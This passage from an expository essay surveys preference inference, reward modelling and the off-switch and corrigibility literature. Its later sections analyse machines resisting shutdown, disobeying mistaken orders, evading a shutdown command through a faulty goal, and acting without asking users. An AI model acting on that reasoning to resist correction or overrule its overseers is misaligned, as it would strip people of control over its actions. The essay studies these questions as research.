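If we reverse the sign of every reward in the sensible explanation, and have the planner work against its rewards instead of for them, the predicted behaviour stays the same and the program grows by only a few characters. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish a man who values his health from one who wants to be ill and consistently acts against his own wishes.

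Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. A full account of someone's biases has to include how strong they are, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what the person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. It also has to settle which choices count as mistakes, and people disagree about that. The near-tie in complexity that they did prove is enough to make Occam's razor fail, because it gives the learner no reason to pick the sensible explanation.

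The one loophole is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which the sensible explanation takes a single character, but only if they already knew that explanation.

### Which assumptions would help

People work out what others want all the time, and they often reach similar answers. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. A designer can give a learner some of them.

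One candidate assumption is that people are reasonably good at getting what they want. This rules out the anti-rational and indifferent explanations of the smoker, but not the fully rational one. Another is that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. A third is that we already know what people want in some tasks. For example, nearly everyone who enters a chess tournament wants to win, so a learner can treat their losing moves as evidence about how they plan. It can then use that evidence to interpret choices where their goals are less obvious.

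Knowing how somebody reached a decision can also help show what they want. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. Her call fits both explanations, even though they involve opposite rewards. A learner could tell them apart if it could detect whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob's manner. But if Alice is human, it would first have to work out which processes in her brain are about cards.

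In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how useful such assumptions are. They simulated 12 kinds of walker looking for rewards on a grid. One was fully rational, five were impatient, short-sighted or wrong about risks, and the other six were copies of these six that also made random errors. A neural network learned from 8,000 demonstrations how the walkers planned, and inferred the rewards they were after. The researchers then planned the best routes for the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward these routes earned.

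| What the learner assumed | Average, all walkers | Fully rational walker |
|---|---|---|
| Walkers are fully rational | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Walkers are Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| Biases unknown, but some true rewards known | 89.5% | 86.9% |
| Biases unknown, but walkers close to rational | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| Nothing about biases or rewards | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the impossibility theorem. Its learner earned almost nothing but predicted behaviour best. On new maps it predicted 72.4% of the rational walker's moves, while the learner that started from near-rationality predicted 63.6%. A system can therefore predict what people will do very well without learning what they want.

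Shah and colleagues were cautious about their method because its neural network planned imprecisely. When they replaced the network with a nearly exact planner and assumed full rationality, the score for the rational walker rose to 98.1%. The score was also above 96% for four of the five biased walkers that made no random errors, probably because most of them still reached the best square, even if by a different route. But it fell below 10% for two of the walkers that did make random errors.

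A learner can do better on a narrower problem. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, from which the learner infers how a person weighs one kind of mistake against the other. A doctor who treats patients whenever their chance of having a disease is above 20%, for example, regards a missed case as four times as bad as a needless treatment. The decision to treat a patient who almost certainly has the disease reveals little about this threshold, so uncertain cases are the most informative. The paper gives conditions under which a learner can recover the exact trade-off even if the person does not decide optimally. This is compatible with the theorem because the conditions restrict how the person can go wrong.

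### A shopper who decides on price

The learner faces a further difficulty if people use heuristics, because their choices may not reflect everything they care about. Suppose Ana chooses phones by take-the-best, deciding by the first cue on which they differ. She checks price first and battery life second. Two phones almost never cost the same, so she almost always buys the cheaper one and rarely considers battery life. But if she weighed everything up, she would pay €4 for each extra hour of battery life.

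A Boltzmann-rational learner watches her choose between pairs of phones. One phone is always €10 cheaper. In half of the pairs it also lasts five hours longer, and in the other half it lasts five hours less. The learner assumes that the utility of a phone is

u = −a × price + b × hours,

and looks for the weights a and b that make her choices most probable. If β is 1, the probability that she picks the cheaper phone in one pair of each kind is

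1/(1 + exp(−10a − 5b)) × 1/(1 + exp(−10a + 5b)).

For any weight on price, this is highest when b is zero. If a is 0.2, for example, it is 0.78 when b is zero but only 0.12 when b is 0.8, the correct weight for someone who values an hour at €4. After 20 choices, the evidence favours the wrong weight over the correct one by more than 100 million to one. An assistant that relied on this estimate would buy Ana a phone with ten hours less battery life to save €1, leaving her €39 worse off by her own standards.

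A learner given her rule would reach a different conclusion from the same data. Her choices show that she looks at price first and prefers to pay less. They provide no evidence about how much she values battery life, so the learner should keep its initial estimate of that.

The learner has to know the environment as well as Ana's values and her planner. In a shop where every phone costs €300, Ana would always choose the longest battery life, and the first learner would conclude that she cares about it a lot, even though her values and her rule are the same in both shops. An assistant can show her two phones at the same price, and that one choice would reveal more about how much she values battery life than a thousand ordinary purchases.

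The environment where someone learned a rule also matters. If all phones used to have similar batteries, Ana's rule served her well when she learned it, and she may not have noticed that batteries now differ. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a version of this idea where a learner treats people's biases as good methods for the environment in which humans evolved. They object that this would be extremely hard in practice, and that it assumes people have the same goals as evolution. The second objection is weaker for rules like Ana's, which people learn during their lives to serve their own goals.

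A record of what was on the shelf may not show a learner which items the shopper noticed. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shop that sells a cheap, dull-looking pack of peanuts and an expensive, flashy one that contains fewer. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

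Freedman and colleagues also simulated a person who had to show a robot a good route across a grid with patches of lava. The person considered only routes that ended at a marked goal, and all of these crossed lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere, so it inferred very inaccurate rewards. In some other tests, wrong assumptions about people's options did no harm on average. Results were worst when the person and the robot each considered options that the other did not, and the person had not considered the best option.

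People's surroundings can also change how much weight they give to each feature. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) describes a theory in which people first categorise a purchase as a treat or a staple, based on similar past purchases. Suppose a fancy jar of jam scores three points higher on quality than a standard one and costs €2 more. In a farm shop, where jam seems like a treat, a shopper might give quality double weight, so the extra quality counts for 6 and the extra cost for 2, and she buys the fancy jar. In a convenience store she might give price double weight instead, so the extra quality counts for 3 and the extra cost for 4, and she buys the standard one. A learner that pooled the two purchases would attribute her inconsistency to random error.

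### The cost of a wrong model

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that irrational people's preferences can be easier to infer than rational people's if the learner has the right model of them. A fully rational person who prefers the train to the plane always takes the train, whether the preference is slight or strong. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it 73% of the time if β times the gap in value between the two is 1, and 95% of the time if it is 3, so a learner who knows β can infer the strength of the preference from how often the person takes the plane.

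Chan and colleagues tested this in a driving simulation in which drivers had one of four sets of preferences, differing in how much they cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever their preferences. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead tried to overtake by leaving the road if they cared enough about speed, so their driving revealed more about what they wanted. The researchers measured the learner's log loss, a penalty for assigning a low probability to the correct answer. Assigning equal probability to all four sets of preferences scores 1.386. The learner scored 1.383 with drivers who planned seven steps ahead, 0.824 with five steps and 0.690 with three.

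They found the same pattern in small, randomly generated decision problems. Seven of the eight types of irrationality they tested made inference more accurate at some strength. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses.

These benefits require a correct model. When the learner wrongly assumed that people were Boltzmann-rational, its estimates could be worse than if it had ignored their choices. Suppose a learner starts with a 50% probability that a diner prefers the café to the donut shop, and assumes that diners choose their preferred place 73% of the time. This diner prefers the café but gives in to temptation and chooses the donut shop three days in a row. The learner's probability that the diner prefers the café falls to 5%.

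In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but misjudged its strength still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann-rationality. However, all the people in these experiments were simulated, and each bias helped only at certain strengths, so we cannot conclude that real people's biases make them easier to understand.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how accurate a model of people has to be for a learner to infer their rewards correctly. Their first theorem shows that when actions vary continuously, as in steering a car, a model can be almost exactly right and still lead the learner to a reward that is badly wrong. The proof constructs a person who differs from the model only at the actions that the learner happens to observe, a coincidence that is unlikely in practice.

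Their second theorem excludes cases like this. Under its assumptions,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between actual and modelled behaviour,

where c measures how sharply people's choices distinguish between similar values. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the error, so each improvement in the model of people brings a better guarantee. But the guarantee does not cover Ana. Her choices between phones would be the same however much she valued battery life, so for that value c is zero.

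Hong and colleagues also tested ten real people, who played a game in which they tried to land a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer where the pad was. The volunteers did not allow enough for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed near-perfect piloting made large errors. As the researchers mixed more of the volunteers' actual behaviour into the learner's model, its errors fell steadily.

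This is encouraging, but the learner had to find only one number, the position of the pad, and it started with the correct assumption that people were trying to land there. Hong and colleagues explicitly assume that the data are sufficient to identify the reward, so their results do not answer Armstrong and Mindermann. The results are also consistent with Chan and colleagues' finding that a wrong model can be worse than none, because a Boltzmann-rational model describes a very short-sighted person poorly.

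### The same assumption in language-model training

Developers who train chatbots on people's judgements usually rely on the Boltzmann-rational model as well. When a rater compares two answers, the reward model gives each a score r, and the training assumes that

P(first answer preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−[r(first) − r(second)])).

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. It is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β set to 1, so if 73% of raters prefer one answer to another, the preferred answer's score is one point higher.

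*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defends the model as a deliberately minimal, local approximation to a complex process, which people can use without believing that human values are really single numbers. This defence is good when developers apply the scores to answers like those the raters compared, but weaker when they optimise hard against the scores, because that can produce answers unlike any the raters saw.

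Raters can also resemble Ana in the phone shop. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a preference label does not show which qualities of an answer decided the comparison, or how important each was. If most of the preferred answers in the data are detailed or polite, the reward model may learn to reward detail and politeness even where they are irrelevant. Suppose raters look at formatting first and check the facts only if the formatting is equally good. If the formatting nearly always differs, their choices will contain almost no evidence that they care about accuracy.

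Another problem arises because developers pool the judgements of many people. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes three people who are each consistent but whose average preferences go round in a circle. The following rankings of three answers have this effect:

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | X | Y | Z |
| Ben | Y | Z | X |
| Clara | Z | X | Y |

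Two of the three raters prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, so the reward model predicts an even split for every pair, although none of the raters is indifferent. Some researchers therefore learn the preferences directly, without scores, and look for a Nash equilibrium between two models, each trained to give an answer that is preferred to the other's. In this example, the equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time.

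The raters' disagreement can even be invisible in pairwise comparisons. Suppose half of the raters rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other half rank them Z, Y, X. Each pair then splits evenly, as it would if every rater tossed a coin. Asking raters to rank all three answers would reveal the difference, because the two groups would produce only two of the six possible orders. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a general proof that identifying the different types of rater requires rankings of at least three answers.

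When raters disagree, someone also has to decide how much each rater's preferences count. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that pooling their comparisons settles this without discussion, because the resulting score depends on how the developers sampled the comparisons and which formula they fitted. Pooling can also give raters a reason to misreport their preferences to influence the result.

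*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also derives how many comparisons a learner needs. The number grows only slightly faster than the number of answers if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but it grows with the square of the number of answers if they depart from the model at all. In the paper's example of a realistic group of raters, the departure is about eight percentage points, thousands of times more than the model can tolerate with 500 answers. Accurate learning therefore takes more comparisons, but this does not make preference training useless.

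### Do language models expect people to be rational?

A language model that assists someone also has to interpret that person's choices during the conversation. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested how well models from 2024 could predict human decisions, using 9,831 problems in which people had chosen between two gambles.

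When GPT-4o reasoned step by step to predict people's choices between gambles, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff. People's actual choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule and at 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. When asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, GPT-4o gave answers that were less rational and closer to what the human participants chose.

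Liu and colleagues then tested the reverse task, inferring preferences from choices. In each of 47 cases, someone had chosen one set of candies over others, and the model had to judge how strongly the choice suggested a liking for a particular candy. GPT-4o's ranking of the cases correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking. However, people also assume in this task that others choose rationally, so human raters who check a model's inferences may miss its mistakes because they make the same ones. The example of the diners who gave in to temptation suggests that people do better when a familiar story makes a bias easy to recognise.

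Later studies show that the problem is not simply too much rationality. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports that language models which simulate people in operations experiments are more rational than real participants on average. However, its figures for one forecasting task show a different pattern. They measure how strongly forecasters reacted to new data, and the best response depends on the environment:

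| Forecaster | Stable environment | Unstable environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0 | 0.94 |
| People | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Llama-70B | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek | 0.15 | 0.26 |

All four models reacted less than people did in both environments. This brought them closer to the ideal in the stable environment but further from it in the unstable one, where people were nearly perfect. A system that used one of these models to predict behavior would underestimate how much people react in both environments and how rational they are in the unstable one.

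Newer models can depart from expected-value reasoning when prompted to. Tak and colleagues found that models which reason at length maximise expected gains when given no other instructions, but are better than other models at imitating how emotions such as fear affect human choices. The assumption of rationality may therefore be partly a default that developers can change.

Imitating people's choices is different from choosing for the same reasons. Sun and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on choices between standard and premium products, describing some purchases as treats and others as routine. Like people, every model chose the premium product more often when the purchase was a treat. But the theory of human choice also predicts that shoppers buying a treat will become less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Among the ten models for which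 the researchers could measure this, both changes occurred in only 26% of the combinations of model and description, and both were opposite to the prediction in 12%.

This experiment tested the models' own choices, not their predictions of other people's. Its results are a reason for caution about an assistant that infers what a user wants from what it would choose in the user's place. The assistant might correctly choose the fancy jam for someone in a farm shop, but misjudge how much more that person would pay for it.

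## When a rational machine should defer to fallible people

An assistant that may have misread its user can check before it acts. Whether it has a reason to check, and to accept a refusal, depends on how sure it is of the user's wishes and how much it trusts the user's judgement. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so a machine that is certain of its goal has a reason to resist shutdown.

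### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled this problem as a game between a machine and a person. The machine wants whatever is best for the person, but is unsure what that is. It has an action in mind and three options:

- Act at once, without giving the person a chance to stop it.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Propose the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the machine off.

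Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. If the person always knows whether the action is good, waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, because she stops the machine whenever the action is bad.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine dealing with a rational person never does worse by waiting. It does strictly better if it thinks that the action might be good and might be bad. The gain over its best alternative is

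min{P(good) × average benefit if good, P(bad) × average harm if bad},

which is min{9, 1} = 1 in this example. The machine doesn't need a separate motive to obey, because its uncertainty about the goal gives it a reason to let the person decide. This is one of the best arguments for ideal rationality as a safe design.

The result depends on the machine's uncertainty and the person's rationality. A machine that is certain the action is worth 10 gains nothing by waiting, and loses if there is any chance that the person will wrongly refuse.

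### How reliable the person has to be

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. For less extreme cases, suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 10 = 9 − 10e.

This exceeds 8 only if e is below 0.1. More generally, if the possible benefit and harm are equal and the machine's probability p that the action is good is above one half, the machine should wait only if e < 1 − p. It should therefore defer to people who are less likely to be wrong than it is.

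| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting if the person errs 5% of the time | Machine waits if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 8.5 | 10% |
| 95% | 9 | 9 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 | 1% |

A rational machine would also defer to less reliable people when a bad action would do more harm. If the loss were 100 instead of 10, a machine that was 99% confident would defer to anyone who erred less than about 9% of the time.

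The threshold can also be much stricter. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant, Rob, considering an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob assigns equal probability to every value between −10 and 90 that the hotel could have for her, so it is 90% sure she would like it. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is accurate. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob should book without asking. This threshold is lower than Rob's 10% chance of being wrong about the hotel because Alice would gain 45 on average from a hotel she liked and lose only 5 from one she disliked.

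Asking also takes people's time. With the original numbers, waiting for a person who errs 5% of the time gains half a point, so the machine should act without her if her time is worth more than that.

People's reliability also varies with the decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a Boltzmann-rational model, in which people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake, so the machine would tend to defer on the most important decisions. But *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* points out that people find long and complicated plans harder to evaluate than single actions. It therefore suggests that the machine ask for approval of small steps. This requires many more questions, and someone can approve every step without seeing where the steps lead.

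### When good rules look like errors

The machine has to estimate e, and its estimate can be far too high if it treats every departure from ideal rationality as an error. Suppose a traveller refuses any hotel with no reviews from the past year and considers nothing else. The rule suits the places she visits, so she is wrong only 5% of the time. But her booking tool counts it as an error to ignore prices, photographs and location, so it sets e at 0.3 instead of 0.05.

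It calculates that waiting is worth 9 − 10 × 0.3 = 6, so it books without her and gets 8 on average, when waiting would have been worth 8.5. The loss of half a point is small, but bad bookings now go ahead 10% of the time instead of 0.5%.

The tool can reach the wrong conclusion even if it doesn't object to her method. If it always proposed its choice and let her decide, she would refuse 14% of its proposals, and about two thirds of those refusals would be correct. A tool that counted every refusal as her mistake would set e at 0.14, above the threshold of 0.1. To do better, it needs evidence about which refusals were right. As with any inference about values, it can't get that evidence from her choices alone.

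Options that people cannot rank cause a similar problem. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that someone who must choose between such options will look less than fully rational to the machine, because she may choose differently next time. Suppose a person cannot rank the options in 30% of her decisions and settles those by tossing a coin, while she errs 5% of the time on the rest. A machine that assumes she always has a preference will estimate her error rate at about 19%, and will stop deferring even on the decisions where she is reliable.

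### Obedience with the wrong model

Even a machine with a correct model of people should not always obey them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a machine that receives an order at each step, learns from the orders what the person wants, and decides whether to comply. The paper proves that if the person sometimes gives bad orders, an optimal machine does better than one that always obeys. The machine can eventually gain more by disobeying when the orders are worse, but it also takes longer to learn from them.

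This proof assumes that the machine's model is correct. In simulations with ten actions and ten features that could matter to the person, Milli and colleagues removed some features from the machine's model. The machine then disobeyed more often than it should have, and could do worse than if it had obeyed every order. Adding irrelevant features made the machine more obedient, and it still did better than if it had always obeyed.

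A machine can disobey a person because its model lacks a feature she cares about. Suppose a hotel booking tool's model covers only price and distance from the station, and is built on the assumption that everyone wants less of both. A traveller tells the tool to book a hotel that is more expensive and further away than another because it has a lift. No weighting of price against distance would justify her instruction, so the tool books the other hotel.

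Milli and colleagues also found that a cruder way of estimating people's values can be safer. The optimal machine combines its prior with the evidence from orders, and weights the orders by its estimate of how rational the person is. A machine that ignores its prior and picks the values that best explain the orders takes the same actions even if that estimate is wrong, because the error rescales the values it infers without changing their ranking. As with the heuristics that beat regression, ignoring information protects the machine against one kind of mistake. This works only if people's errors follow the Boltzmann pattern, and it does not help when the machine's model is missing a feature.

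To detect missing features, Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the machine obeys its first ten orders and checks how often its own estimate after a single order would have led it to obey. If that share is much below 100%, its model probably lacks something, so it should go on obeying. They conclude that machines should eventually judge for themselves which orders to follow, but should "err on the side of obedience" until their models are better.

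*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) argues that the same errors that break the rest of the machine can also break checks like this. If a programming error makes the machine treat two different actions as one, it will predict the person's orders perfectly and still carry out the wrong action.

Carey's main example is a machine that gives no weight to the possibility of a sign error in its reward function, though the chance of one is 10%. In half of the faulty cases, it takes an action with a payoff of −50 for the person, whatever she orders. This contributes 0.05 × (−50) = −2.5 to the expected result. No payoff in the game exceeds 2, so on average the person loses by using the machine.

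Adding a shutdown command does not help if the machine decides whether to obey it, because the faulty machine calculates that it should carry on. If the designers instead hard-code it to stop on command, the person can get 1 point when the machine works and 0 when it does not, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty machine may find a route on which it never receives the command. If the designers reward it for shutting down, a large enough reward makes even a working machine shut down when it should be useful.

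Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem still holds, but only for a machine whose uncertainty includes the possibility of the error. Carey therefore recommends a small, separately verified module that can shut the machine down even if the machine's goals and beliefs are wrong. The designers would also have to ensure that the machine has no incentive to remove the module.

### Listening without deferring

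Even a machine that wants to hear a person's opinion might not act on it. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes an ideal agent expect a worse result. Neth points out that deferring also means giving up the option of overruling the answer. If Alice's answers are misleading 2% of the time, deferring to her is worth slightly less than the 40 that Rob expects from booking at once. Hearing her answer while staying free to ignore it is worth exactly 40, because even if she refused, Rob would still expect the booking to be worth more than nothing and would go ahead.

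Good's theorem also requires the agent to be certain that it will maximise expected utility and update by Bayes's rule. Real machines can only approximate this, and Neth argues that an agent with any doubt about its own updating can have a reason to refuse free information. Agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes can also have a reason to refuse it. The argument that ideal rationality is safe may therefore not apply to machines that only approximate it.

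The machine may also know something that the person does not. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant with code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

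| User's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1 should refuse, since running the code would be worth −1 on average, and a user with version 2 should agree. The average result of always asking is 1. The assistant can do better by asking only about new code and running old code without asking. The user then knows that any question is about new code, and the average rises to 1.75. Both players are rational and want the same thing, yet under the best policy the assistant sometimes runs code without asking the user.

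Garber and colleagues found cases in which an assistant defers less often when the user knows more. But if the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed, always deferring is among the best policies. Designers can therefore reduce this problem by making machines explain what they know. A partial explanation may not be enough, because Garber and colleagues also show that letting the assistant tell the user slightly more can make it defer less.

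### Should deference depend on a calculation?

A machine that defers because it is uncertain will defer less as it learns. If people err 5% of the time, a machine with the original payoffs will stop waiting for them once it is more than 95% confident. Defenders of the ideal can reply that this is correct, because by then the machine is less likely to be wrong than people are. This is a good reply if the machine's confidence is justified. But if it is 99% confident and right only 90% of the time, it gets 8 on average, when deferring would have given it 8.5.

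Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much uncertainty makes it less useful. They can at least avoid systems that rely on a single best guess about people's values. In each of 1,000 simulations in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the machine learned values from 30 noisy choices. It never deferred when it used only a best guess. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that most real systems will treat their goals as settled. If so, the argument from uncertainty would not apply to them.

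The alternative is to make deference unconditional. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving shutdown instructions lexical priority. The machine ranks options first by whether they obey the instruction, and considers its task only to break ties. No reward for finishing the task can then outweigh disobedience. This ranking violates the continuity axiom, because any chance of disobedience makes a gamble worse than obeying and leaving the task undone. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, also puts deference first, followed by keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth and avoiding large side effects, with the task last.

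Unconditional deference passes on people's mistakes. If someone errs 30% of the time, always waiting for her decision yields 6 points on average, while acting without her yields 8. But this comparison assumes that the machine has the payoffs right. Suppose a bad action loses 100 points, although the machine's goal sets the loss at 10. Acting is then worth −1 on average, while waiting for her is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 100 = 3.3. She can be a worse judge than the machine in most cases and still be worth obeying, provided that she recognises harms its goal leaves out.

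A machine may also resist shutdown before anyone orders it. Thornley proved that a machine that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and that useful machines will often have such preferences. A machine with a preferential gap between the two outcomes would have no reason to give anything up to bring about either. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that a machine's preference about the button before a request does not determine how it will respond to the request. A machine that cares about respecting people's wishes may prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. This is plausible, but it depends on developers having instilled that concern.

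Designers can also make a machine treat orders to stop differently from other orders. A mistaken order to stop usually just leaves a task unfinished, while a mistaken order to act can cause new harm. A booking tool could therefore always stop when told to, but question an instruction to spend a traveller's savings on one hotel. For a self-driving car on a motorway, "stop" would have to mean pulling over safely, so its designers would need to define a safe stop in advance.

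## Aligning AI to what people would want if they were ideally rational

A traveller who tells a booking tool to spend her savings on one hotel may be making a mistake. The tool could do what she would have asked for if she had known more and thought more carefully, instead of obeying her or asking whether she is sure. An AI that acted on such idealised preferences would use ideal rationality as a filter, satisfying only the preferences that pass.

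### From true preferences to coherent extrapolated volition

In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their "true" preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a suitable state of mind. He thought that social policy should count only true preferences, and should also leave out antisocial ones, such as those based on sadism, envy and malice. Leaving out antisocial preferences does not correct an error, because a sadist can be well informed and perfectly consistent.

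The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test for individual desires in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). The person calls the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly, a process Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy, and any desire that survives counts as rational. Someone who has avoided dogs since one bit him as a child might lose his aversion by dwelling on how rarely dogs bite. If the aversion survived, it would count as rational even though it came from a single bite.

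Another philosopher, Peter Railton, treated the fully informed person as an adviser. In his 1986 example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the real Lonnie to want clear fluids, so on Railton's view clear fluids are good for him. Railton asks what the adviser would want for the real person because the adviser's own needs are different. For example, someone who knows a city perfectly doesn't need a map, but would want a lost version of himself to have one.

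These accounts deal with one person at a time, but Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied the idea to all of humanity and proposed it as the first goal to give a superintelligent AI. The AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. In the simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A and his volition is for box B.

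A harder example requires a prediction about Fred's character. Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the killing, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it.

Yudkowsky says three things should make the AI cautious. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, muddle is how far it contradicts itself, and distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. The AI would act where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree and leave options open where humanity's course is unpredictable. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. By the end of the essay, Yudkowsky was no longer sure that the rules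 about agreement belonged in the starting design, which he expected people's extrapolated wishes to revise or replace.

### The case for idealising

Some choices are plainly mistakes. In some energy markets, several companies sell exactly the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise idealising preferences in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, but even they accept that these customers would rather pay less. An assistant that switched them to a cheaper tariff would give them what they already wanted.

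People also act on false beliefs. Kazeev and Phan cite surveys in which typical respondents in rich countries underestimated the share of the world's children who are vaccinated and overestimated extreme poverty. Someone who chose a charity based on these beliefs might well choose another after seeing the figures.

Other people can exploit a system that takes every choice at face value. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a record of choices looks the same whether someone puts work before friends out of ambition or under social pressure. If a company gets people to scroll compulsively, a recommender that learns from their behaviour will treat scrolling as something they like. Idealisation gives developers a reason to discount such evidence.

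A moral argument also supports aligning AI to idealized preferences. An AI built in 1800 to serve the prevailing preferences of the time might have helped to preserve slavery. Yudkowsky suspects that some practices now considered normal will horrify later generations, and wants an AI to allow for that possibility instead of making today's values permanent.

These cases require very different amounts of idealisation. The energy customer needs only arithmetic and would agree as soon as someone showed her the bill. An AI predicting humanity's future moral views would have to model changes that nobody has yet experienced.

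### Is there a consistent person underneath?

Preference purification is economists' term for trying to work out what people would choose if they made no reasoning errors. This is difficult when people's choices are inconsistent but none is clearly a mistake. In a 1990 experiment, students who were given a mug and asked to sell it valued it at a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at a median of $3.12. If Ana's valuation varied in the same way and an AI assistant sold her mug for $5, she would be $1.88 better off by the lower valuation and $2.12 worse off by the higher one. The assistant could not tell which valuation was her real one just from the fact that they differed.

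Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes each person has an "inner rational agent" with complete and consistent preferences that has to act through an error-prone mind. They find no psychological evidence for such an agent. Some economists identify it with the slow, reflective thinking that Kahneman contrasts with quick intuition. But reflective thinking evolved later than intuition and mostly helps it with difficult problems, so there is no reason to expect reflection to produce a complete set of preferences by itself.

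Their main thought experiment concerns Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is displayed more prominently. They imagine a SuperReasoner who has Joe's feelings, but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and all published information. The SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how it would affect his health. These facts may still not determine how much pleasure is worth how much health. If they don't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by choosing whichever is displayed more prominently. A theorist could insist that a rational person must rank the two, but the theorist would have to invent that ranking, so it would not be a preference Joe already had.

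Many people give inconsistent answers to a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais:

| | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2.5 million, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $500,000 | 10% chance of $2.5 million |

They take the safer gamble in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. Let the utility of nothing be 0, that of $2.5 million be 1 and that of $500,000 be x. Preferring the safer gamble in the first choice requires

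x > 0.1 + 0.89x, or x > 10/11.

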